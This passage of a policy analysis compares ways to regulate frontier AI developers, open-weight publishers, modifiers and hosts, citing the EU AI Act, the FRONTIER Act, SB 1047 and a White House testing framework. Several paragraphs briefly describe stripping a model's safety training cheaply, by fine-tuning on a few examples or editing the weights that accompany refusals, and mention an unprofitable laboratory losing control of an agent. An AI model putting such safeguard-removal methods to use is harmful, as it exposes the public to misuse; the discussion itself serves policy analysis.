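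This case is close to real ones. Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the 10^26 threshold. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so by the formula from the first section, training takes about 6 × 104 billion operations per token. To reach 10^26, Moonshot would have needed to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, several times more than developers of open models have usually reported. Its extra post-training also counts, so nobody outside the company can be sure of the total. But on this rough estimate, K3.1 Pro is probably below the threshold, even though it is one of the strongest downloadable models in the world.

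### Why training compute misleads

Compute thresholds became popular because, for several years, bigger training runs were the main way to get better models. Laws often use stand-ins for danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to that, but they think compute is becoming a worse one.

A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the operations that a model such as OpenAI's o1 uses to reason at run time. A developer can therefore make a system more capable without changing the figure on which the law depends. It can also divide a task among dozens of small models. Each might be well below 10^26 operations even if the group is more dangerous than a single large model.

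Small models have also improved quickly. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's framework and reports cover its frontier models. A very large developer therefore wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for a mini model below the threshold, even if it trained that model on the outputs of a covered one.

Another problem is deciding which computing to count toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention computing used to generate artificial training data, to repeat part of a run after a failure, or to try a technique that didn't work. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^25 for post-training, for a total of 9.7 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If it used another 6 × 10^24 to generate training data, counting those operations would bring the total to 1.03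 × 10^26 and make the company a frontier developer.

The FRONTIER Act partly answers the question by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention synthetic training data or abandoned runs. If state and federal officials answered the question differently, the same model could be covered in one place and not in another. The issue matters more now that post-training is a larger share of the work. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put it at 10–20% of the total by mid-2025, compared with about 1% when lawmakers first wrote such thresholds.

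Uncertain accounting also makes the threshold easier to avoid. A company that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would lose almost no capability, since noticeable gains usually take far more than 1% extra computing. Regulators could inspect training records, but that would take scarce time away from safety and put it into checking arithmetic. Very capable companies would probably cross the threshold anyway because they want much larger models, but companies just behind them have more freedom to stay below it.

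A fixed threshold can cover too many developers as well as too few. Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030 suggests that the threshold will soon cover many developers who are far behind the frontier. The FRONTIER Act lets an official adjust the thresholds by regulation, but only upwards. The official could therefore exempt older models, but if developers learned to produce dangerous capabilities with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

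Compute is still useful as a first filter. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and a home computer is far too slow to reach 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore good at excluding hobbyists, but much less reliable at identifying everyone who has a dangerous model.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage on the company. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say the figure is only an illustration. A law could use another amount, count only computing costs, or combine spending with a compute threshold. They accept that combining the two, as the FRONTIER Act does, could be a sensible step towards their approach.

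Their first argument is that companies change more slowly than models. Legislators can more easily track which firms spend billions on AI than which training method currently works best. A high spending threshold would also let the few people in government who understand frontier AI concentrate on a handful of firms instead of checking hundreds of models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because developers keep changing their models, connecting them to new tools and using them in new ways. A regulator can approve a drug because it stays the same after it leaves the factory. A bank can become dangerous overnight through a bad decision, so regulators supervise the bank as well as its products.

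Some dangers come from how a company operates or how its models interact, rather than from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method, hire someone who sabotages its systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. Two models might also be riskier together than apart. For example, a developer might have a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. A rule that assessed each model separately could miss the risk that the agent gets that knowledge from the weaker model.

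The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence for this argument than any available when Ball and Ramakrishnan made it. The models' abilities contributed to them, but so did OpenAI's poorly isolated software store, its staff's advice not to stop a suspicious run, and the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. An inspector who examined only the finished model would have learned little about those failures.

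Regulating the company also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers fine-tune, combine and update their systems all the time. A law based on models has to specify which of those changes require a new report, and the FRONTIER Act leaves much of that to future regulations. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require covered companies to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and to report big decisions between those regular reports.

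They reject a trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities, at least for now. Researchers still disagree about how to measure many of these capabilities, and a developer might avoid testing for one if finding it would bring the developer under the law. The second objection is a good one against relying on a company's own tests, and it doesn't apply to their spending threshold.

A developer could try to evade these rules by dividing its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators already address similar evasion in banking and employment law by treating companies under common control as one. The FRONTIER Act does the same when it counts affiliates. Because there are so few frontier firms, an attempt to hide one would probably be obvious.

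The choice of financial measure may matter more. A well-funded laboratory could spend $3 billion in three years on models for its own use and sell nothing. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would both leave it in the lower tier because it has no revenue; the FRONTIER Act's large tier requires revenue above $50 million as well as high spending. The laboratory would have to report a critical safety incident, but it wouldn't have to publish a report on a model it never released. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion in at least one of those years. Anthropic's framework would cover it on the same condition if its models were very large, because high spending is then enough without revenue.

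This gap is serious for risks that arise inside a company, because an unprofitable laboratory can lose control of an agent as easily as a profitable one. A spending test fits those risks better than a revenue test. Removing the revenue requirement from the large tier would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act without affecting small actors.

### Developers that spend too little to count

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is weaker against developers that produce capable models cheaply. At $2 per chip per hour, the final training run for Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $8 million. Even if salaries, data, experiments, failed runs and other expenses made the total 20 times as large, it would be only $160 million. The developer would need to spend 125 times the cost of that run to reach $1 billion.

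The calculation shows that a developer could release a strong model while spending well below the threshold. It is not an estimate of what Moonshot spends. The company has trained larger models since, and its total research budget could be far higher. Chinese developers' published costs are also disputed, as in DeepSeek's case.

This problem gets worse as training methods improve. Suppose that a developer spends $200 million a year, one-fifth of the threshold, and that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year. In about a year and a half, $200 million would buy the training that $1 billion buys today. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would take about 11 months. Frontier companies would still be above the threshold because they would be spending billions on better models, but the smaller developer would remain below it with a model as capable as those that worried lawmakers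 when they set the figure.

Distillation makes spending an even worse measure. A company that trains on a stronger model's outputs benefits from research that somebody else paid for. The FRONTIER Act counts what a developer pays or incurs, so outputs obtained through false accounts would add very little to the developer's total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a rule for the biggest companies may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. If only a few firms had such models, they suggest, lawmakers could write a separate entity-based rule for those firms. If the models were widely available, limits on owning and using them might be necessary, but those limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They say they have no very good answer. They argue that rules for frontier companies would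 still be needed, because the most advanced systems would continue to bring new dangers.

That reply works for loss of control during training, because an efficient follower is usually months behind the leading companies and so is less likely to be the first to build an agent that behaves in some new and dangerous way. It works less well for misuse, because people can misuse a follower's published weights no matter how little the developer spent. The lag of four to seven months gives regulators time to learn from the leading models, but a law that covers only large developers gives them no power over the follower's release.

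Lowering the threshold would help only partly. At $100 million a year, Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover the foreign publisher in the table, but also the start-up. It would still miss a developer that did the same work for $50 million. Each reduction brings in more companies that pose little danger, and the capable developer that spends the least may still fall below the threshold.

A rule based on measured capability might work better for downloadable models. The objection that developers would avoid testing for dangerous capabilities is weaker here, because AISI, CAISI or anyone else with enough hardware can test published weights without the developer's help. AISI and CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 show that governments can already do some of this, but those tests came after release. A regulator would need earlier access to use test results in deciding whether a company should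 publish a model, and a company below every size threshold would have no duty to provide that access.

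## Rules for companies that publish model weights

The foreign publisher in the last section's example released a near-frontier model and still fell below every American threshold. Lawmakers can cover such a company by attaching duties to publishing weights, whatever the company's size. They then have four main options for how to treat it compared with a developer that keeps an equally capable model closed.

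| Treatment | Who decides on release | On what evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The publisher | Whatever it chooses to collect | Whenever it likes |
| Same duties as a closed developer | The publisher, though a regulator or auditor may check its work | Its own tests and documents, usually about the model as released | Around release, with reports afterwards |
| Stricter testing before release | A regulator, an outside evaluator, or the publisher under fixed rules | Tests of versions that someone has altered to be as dangerous as possible | Before the weights go online |
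| Ban above a capability level | Whoever sets the level and measures models against it | Tests for particular dangerous capabilities | Before release, and until someone changes the level |

Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator can correct a mistaken ban more easily than a mistaken exemption. This favours caution with models whose danger is uncertain. It doesn't justify restricting every small open model, and most of the proposals below would not restrict weak models.

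### Duties that survive publication

Giving publishers the same duties as closed developers sounds neutral, but several of those duties stop working once the weights are public.

| Duty | Effect after publication |
|---|---|
| Test before release | Still works, if the tests include altered versions |
| Publish documentation | Still works, and outsiders can check it against the model itself |
| Report incidents | Works only for incidents that the publisher hears about |
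| Monitor use | Works only on the publisher's own service |
| Recall or shut down the model | Works only on the publisher's own service |

Documentation may even work better for open models, because a regulator can check it without the developer's help.

Testing needs more changes. Tse and colleagues recommend worst-case tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because ordinary tests show only the minimum an attacker could get out of the weights. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models, so tests with the safeguards in place are most misleading for the models that matter most. Toh and Jain cite a study that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

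Publishers have some substitutes for monitoring downloaded copies of their models. They can watch for misuse on their own hosted version and assume that people misuse downloaded copies in similar ways. They can also build a hidden signature into the weights that helps investigators trace a modified version back to its source. Tse and colleagues accept that a determined user can remove such signatures with some effort.

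A shutdown duty is the hardest to adapt to published weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to stay able to stop a system running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take these steps and fine it up to $20 million a day for refusing.

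The bill covers a company only if it meets the dollar thresholds and offers the system through a hosted service or similar interface. A publisher that only uploads weights would therefore have no duties under the bill, even though nobody can switch off its model. A large company that uploads weights and also sells access might be covered. It could close its own service quickly, but the downloaded copies would keep running.

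The bill is unclear about whether a company could comply with a shutdown order by closing its service. If it could, the order would do nothing about copies of the weights. If the company must be able to stop every copy, it can't publish weights at all without breaking the law, and the ordinary penalty is up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. The shutdown duty would then amount to a ban on open weights for the largest companies, even though Congress hadn't openly chosen one. The bill requires the department to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions each year, so an official might decide the question.

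The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders have the same limitation. They could stop a company from publishing, but would achieve little afterwards.

### The EU's exemption and where it ends

The EU AI Act combines the first two treatments. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A model whose licence forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, even if anyone can download it.

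The exemption ends when a model has "systemic risk", which roughly means that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model doesn't present systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

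The publisher of a systemic-risk model has the same duties as a closed developer. According to Tse and colleagues, it must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, which the exemption would otherwise have made unnecessary.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American 10^26, and the difference matters most for publishers. The hypothetical foreign publisher's model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would be well above the EU threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is below it, but the model would be above it if the true figure were three times as high. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass 10^25 after training on about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large open model, so it is probably above the EU threshold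 and below the American one.

A lower threshold has the drawback of covering more models that have fallen far behind the frontier. Developers can contest the presumption, which helps, but this takes work from both the company and the Commission.

A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that publishers can't easily monitor misuse after release and steers them towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models. They add that Mistral had reportedly committed to it.

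The publisher decides whether to release a model, because the EU AI Act doesn't require the Commission's prior approval. The Commission can later order a developer to restrict or recall a model, but with open weights, the order can't affect copies people have already downloaded. The EU has therefore adapted its guidance to open models more than it has adapted its enforcement powers.

### The White House testing framework

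The United States took a different approach in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. Officials get access up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House described the testing framework to leading AI companies in a closed meeting, but didn't publish it.

Details of the White House's plan to test AI models come from unnamed people who knew about it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people who described an exemption for open models generally. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities would be tested, which exempted American open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*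 (Hess, 2026) also described the exemption as one for American companies. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials had told companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt too. These reports are compatible, because a general exemption for open models would cover both American and Chinese ones.

The exemption matters less for Chinese models than for American ones. A voluntary American programme couldn't have made Moonshot submit anything, and CAISI can test a model by downloading it after publication, as it did with Kimi K3. But with the exemption, the programme loses the chance to test American open models before release, when a bad result would be most useful.

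The exemption has two plausible explanations. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Open models were also months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so it was reasonable to have scarce evaluators test only the leading models.

However, the second reason supports a capability threshold rather than an exemption for all models with open weights. Under the rule as reported, a company could avoid a government request to test a model by publishing its weights. This is backwards for safety, because nobody can correct the open version. Officials may have seen the problem, since Xinhua's sources said that initially exempt open models might need review later if their capabilities jumped.

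The secrecy makes the rule hard to assess. Xinhua, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, noted that companies and the White House might disagree about which capabilities count as state-of-the-art. According to UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the administration had shown the framework to only a few companies.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

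The meeting came less than two weeks after a public dispute over open weights. Reports in July suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. More than 270 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face and Mistral, had signed it by 3 August.

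The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep suppliers competing, and prevent customers from being locked in to one company. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

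They ask the government for computing power for researchers and start-ups, shared data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They think any protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that its maker can withdraw, but published weights cannot be withdrawn, so harm may be demonstrated only when it is too late to act. Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the publisher, who should release an advanced model only with credible evidence that its risks are manageable. This standard has the opposite weakness, because nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker.

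Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a statement on 27 July that the company had ever called for a ban, and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not hinder attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

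Amodei instead wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also supports chip export controls and action against large-scale distillation. He disagrees with the letter mainly over whether wide access favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

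Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position, and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that benefit from cheap models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that extra scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, where established companies shape safety rules to keep out competitors. But OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, signed the letter a few days after its launch.

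It was easy for them to sign because the letter opposes prohibition but doesn't rule out testing, and even praises rigorous evaluation. The dispute is over whether testing should be mandatory and what should happen when a model does badly. Amodei's statement leaves the second question open. This matters because a closed model with dangerous biological knowledge might pass if its developer filters requests and watches accounts. Publishers of open weights can't rely on those controls, so an open model with the same knowledge would probably fail. Mandatory testing with a pass mark would therefore work much like a ban on open weights above a capability level. Without a pass mark, testing would warn governments and defenders but leave the publisher to decide whether to release the model.

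Better safeguards inside the weights could change this. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training a model in modules. Tse and colleagues describe similar work that would let a publisher leave out the dangerous parts at release, but they say researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale.

### Promoting American open models

Some proposals aim to get more people using American open models. Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from adopting these models and work with companies to remove those barriers. The department would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for censorship, data security, weak safeguards and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American models. A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source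 AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

The bill assigns its work to the department, so publishers would be as free as they are now. Public comparisons could still help a hospital choose a model. They would do less to prevent misuse, because an attacker might choose a model that was found to have weak safeguards.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes protection from antitrust law for companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. Leading American companies want this protection so that they can work together against theft and distillation, because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors.

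The reasoning is that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too rare and irregular to plan around. Once weights are public, many hosts can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

Of the proposals, only this one would reward a company for accepting outside tests before it publishes. It would need evaluators who are free to fail a model. A company might lose valuable legal protection if a failed test made it miss its schedule, so it would have a strong incentive to choose a lenient evaluator. A rule that counted a failed test as a valid reason for delay would weaken that incentive.

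### More cautious release and a closed top tier

The most detailed proposal for publishers is a framework that Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 for Concordia AI and Z.AI, which itself publishes model weights. It starts from the idea that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody controls where they use it. The framework also takes into account how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model might be acceptable once defences have improved.

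The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if even a maliciously altered version would carry acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model gradually, only to vetted users, or only through its own service. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others prepare.

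Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the main example of a staged release. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened its paid service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety tests. A staged release can give defenders a head start, but this one didn't stop the published model from producing the cheap Firefox attacks described earlier.

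The framework leaves the decision with the developer and sets no numerical limit on open release, so a company could apply it sincerely or use it to justify what it already planned. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. If the frontier moves quickly, a model could be dangerous in absolute terms and still qualify for these lighter checks. The framework omits loss of control because its authors found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk, though they say they would add it if such evidence appeared.

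Toh and Jain propose stricter rules, which divide AI systems into three tiers. The weights of top-tier systems would stay closed to the public. Only vetted organisations could access them, and their use would be recorded. Weak models for education could be fully open. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, area of use and demonstrated safety. If these criteria put a system in different tiers, the highest would apply.

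That last rule makes the top tier, "Full-Scale Frontier AI", broader than its name suggests. A system offered for autonomous operation, or for use in financial markets or aviation, would belong there even if it was small and not very capable. This could prevent a start-up from publishing a modest trading model that posed no catastrophic risk. The capability measure is a problem for a different reason, which is that Toh and Jain describe the top tier as at or near the frontier, and the frontier moves. If the boundary moves with it, this year's closed models will become eligible for release without becoming safer, but if the boundary stays fixed, it will cover more and more developers as training gets cheaper.

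### Publishers in other countries

A national rule can delay the best downloadable model only until someone in another country publishes an equally good one. Suppose an American company finishes an open model in January, a testing rule holds it back until July, and a Chinese company publishes an equivalent in March. The rule then delays attackers by two months instead of six, or not at all if a better Chinese model was already available in January.

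Most of the strongest publishers of model weights are Chinese, so an American release rule would currently do little to limit what attackers can download, though it would prepare for a time when American companies lead again. This limited effect is the best practical argument for the letter's side. A decision by Moonshot or Z.AI can therefore matter more than an act of Congress. According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models alike but emphasise content control more than testing for unexpected behaviour. Tse and colleagues report that a Chinese standards committee has called for shared rules on risk warnings and prohibited uses for open models, but this call is not a binding limit on release.

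The EU has more influence abroad because its AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Companies that want European customers therefore have a reason to comply, but a company that uploads weights and earns nothing in Europe has much less to lose, and Europeans could still download the files.

The Leadership Act and the safe harbour wouldn't bind foreign publishers either, but they could partly work without doing so. If better American models drew businesses away from Chinese ones, those businesses might benefit even though attackers could still choose any model. However, while American releases stronger than the best Chinese model would win users under the safe harbour, they would also let anyone download a more capable model than before. Weaker releases would add little risk but might not win many users.

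Testing every capable model and keeping the weights of the most capable ones closed both require international agreement to work fully. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to include China, and thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Toh and Jain suggest a global standards body like the one that publishes internet protocols. Companies follow those protocols because their products wouldn't connect otherwise, but a model would still work if its publisher ignored a release standard. Without an agreement, a government that wants to limit access to foreign weights has to regulate the companies that store and run them within its borders.

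## Rules for people who modify, host or run open models

Besides the companies that store and run open models, a government can regulate the people who download, change or sell them. There are many such people and most do nothing dangerous, so lawmakers need a way to identify the few who might. So far they have mainly tried to do this by measuring how much computing power someone used to change a model.

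### When a modifier becomes a developer

The EU AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", roughly the person or company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the change took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

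The hypothetical foreign publisher's model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is 10^25. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes it for 30 days on eight rented chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

8 × 4 × 10^14 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 8.3 × 10^21 operations

Eight chips running for a month would perform about 0.08% of the 10^25 operations needed to reach the threshold, and would take about a century to reach it. At $2 per chip per hour, the month would cost $11,520 and reaching the threshold would cost about $14 million.

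If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much computing power the original model took to train, the Commission uses a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. A publisher that keeps its training compute secret can therefore change who counts as a provider. In the example, the threshold would fall from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24.

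A small actor could pass the lower of the two fixed thresholds by running eight chips for about four months. The start-up could then become the provider of a modified weak model, although it would be far below the threshold for a near-frontier one. The Commission chose a relative test because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model, and it wanted to treat modifiers of large and small models equally. That is fair to modifiers, but it sets the lowest threshold for the models least likely to be dangerous.

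A modifier who becomes a provider has lighter duties than the original developer. The modifier has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and training-data summary cover only the data used to make it. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change.

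Developers don't face this test when they change their own models. The Commission treats everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model, so Moonshot's extra training of Kimi K3 to produce K3.1 Pro wouldn't create a second one. If another company did the same work, it would have to compare the computing power it used with the one-third threshold. The difference makes sense because Moonshot already has a provider's duties for the original model.

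According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. People who modify a model and keep it to themselves aren't providers, because they haven't put anything on the market.

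SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, set a fixed compute threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible for the result as a new covered model. The EU's one-third threshold is close to this for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, at 3.3 × 10^25. It would be ten times higher for a model trained with ten times as much compute, while California's would have stayed the same.

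The bill's $10 million cost condition would have made little difference at first. At $2 per chip per hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so anyone who met the computation condition would easily have met the cost condition too. If a dollar bought 30% more computation each year, that cost would take more than five years to fall to $10 million.

### Why size misses dangerous changes

A test based on the size of a modification can identify a company that puts as much work into someone else's model as a developer would, but not someone who removes a model's safeguards, because that takes so little computation. For example, training Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 6 × 10^17 operations, given 104 billion active weights and six operations per weight per token. Even the Commission's fixed threshold for models with systemic risk is more than five million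 times higher.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) calls this a regulatory blind spot. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Modifiers can also do this without further training, by finding the pattern of activity inside the network that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it.

Adding dangerous skills takes more work, but the computing required can still be far below the threshold. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss could spend $1 million or more on computing. At the same rental price, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the 10^25 needed in the start-up example. The same $1 million would have been a tenth of the amount in SB 1047's cost condition.

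A compute threshold low enough to cover the removal of safeguards would also cover a hospital that adapts a model to its patient records, and practically everyone else who fine-tunes. The two changes differ in their training examples and in how the model behaves afterwards, and the number of operations doesn't measure either.

The Commission's guidelines make the one-third figure only indicative, and the underlying question is whether a change significantly affects the model's risk. A regulator could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model has that effect, even if it takes minutes. But the FAQ presents the one-third figure as the test itself, and most modifiers would reasonably rely on that. They also couldn't easily predict which small changes a regulator would later consider significant.

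The alternative is to make the original publisher responsible for small changes. SB 1047 did this by requiring developers to take reasonable care over derivatives of their models, including versions that others had fine-tuned with less computing power than the bill's threshold. A publisher can reasonably expect someone to remove the safeguards, and can test for the consequences before release. It can't foresee every use of specialised data, so a duty to prevent all harm from derivatives would be hard to meet. A duty to test altered versions is more realistic, but it couldn't be enforced against a publisher beyond the law's reach.

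A similar problem arises when developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them. The experiment that Gomes cites also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training examples, test the result and withdraw it, because the customer never receives the weights.

### Other points of control

Several other kinds of rule don't depend on how much a model has been modified. Each relies on someone who can see part of what happens to a model after release.

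| Point of control | What it can observe | How a copy escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Host that stores weights | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts and download counts | Someone uploads it elsewhere or passes it on privately |
| Host that runs models | Customers' requests and the model's answers | The user moves it to hardware they control |
| Company that sells a product using the model | Its own changes, test results and complaints | Someone uses the model without buying the product |
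| Owner of the licence | Published derivatives and commercial products | The user ignores the terms in private |
| Police and prosecutors | The harm and whatever evidence the offender leaves | The offender hides the model's role or lives abroad |

### What hosts can remove

Hugging Face is the most obvious place to start. It is an American company, so Congress can regulate it even when a model's publisher is Chinese. But Gomes cites more than two million public models on the site by 2025, and the site now has over three million. If that growth took about a year, people added roughly 2,700 models a day, too many for staff to test individually.

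Most of those models are too weak to matter for frontier safety. A host could concentrate on derivatives of the strongest models, especially those advertised in their descriptions as no longer refusing requests. It would have to work quickly. The model gpt-oss-120b gets more than 3 million downloads a month, and at that rate a model would be downloaded about 700,000 times in the week a host might take to review a complaint. The number of people downloading it would be lower, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly.

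Hosts already remove some models under their own policies. In 2022 a YouTuber trained an open model on posts from a message board known for abuse and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. The company disabled downloads within days, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies appeared on other sites.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2025, after Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people under pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. When one host removes a model, users can upload it to another, including hosts where American law would be hard to enforce, such as the large repository Alibaba runs in China.

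A host can block exact copies of a removed file by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this stops only people who upload the file unchanged. Comparing the weights works better, because a lightly fine-tuned model's weights stay close to the original's. But a close match shows only that one model came from another, and thousands of harmless derivatives would be just as close.

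Under the EU AI Act, a repository doesn't take on a developer's duties for models that other people upload. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer that uploads the model as the provider, not the repository's owner. The EU's separate Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept reports of illegal content, and they can become liable if they know about such content and don't act promptly. But a model isn't illegal merely because it no longer refuses requests, so a duty to remove illegal content only helps if another law defines which models are illegal to distribute.

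American law has a similar gap. Since May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not cover the models that produce such images.

A workable duty for hosts would probably cover a short official list of models that a public body had tested and found dangerous, along with obvious derivatives. It wouldn't remove the copies people already have, but it would make the models harder for casual users to find. Hosts that run models could also refuse to run listed ones and, because they see the requests, report customers who appear to be planning an attack.

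### Sellers, buyers and licences

Companies that build products on open models are easier to hold responsible because they can be identified and have assets. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation if defective software injures them or damages their property. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A business that fine-tunes a model and sells it may therefore have to pay for harm caused by defects it introduced.

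The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect most hobbyists. Gomes accepts that liability creates incentives for commercial actors but does not address non-commercial misuse. Limiting liability to commercial actors is right if the aim is to make companies careful, but it does little about someone who deliberately uses a model to cause harm and cannot pay compensation.

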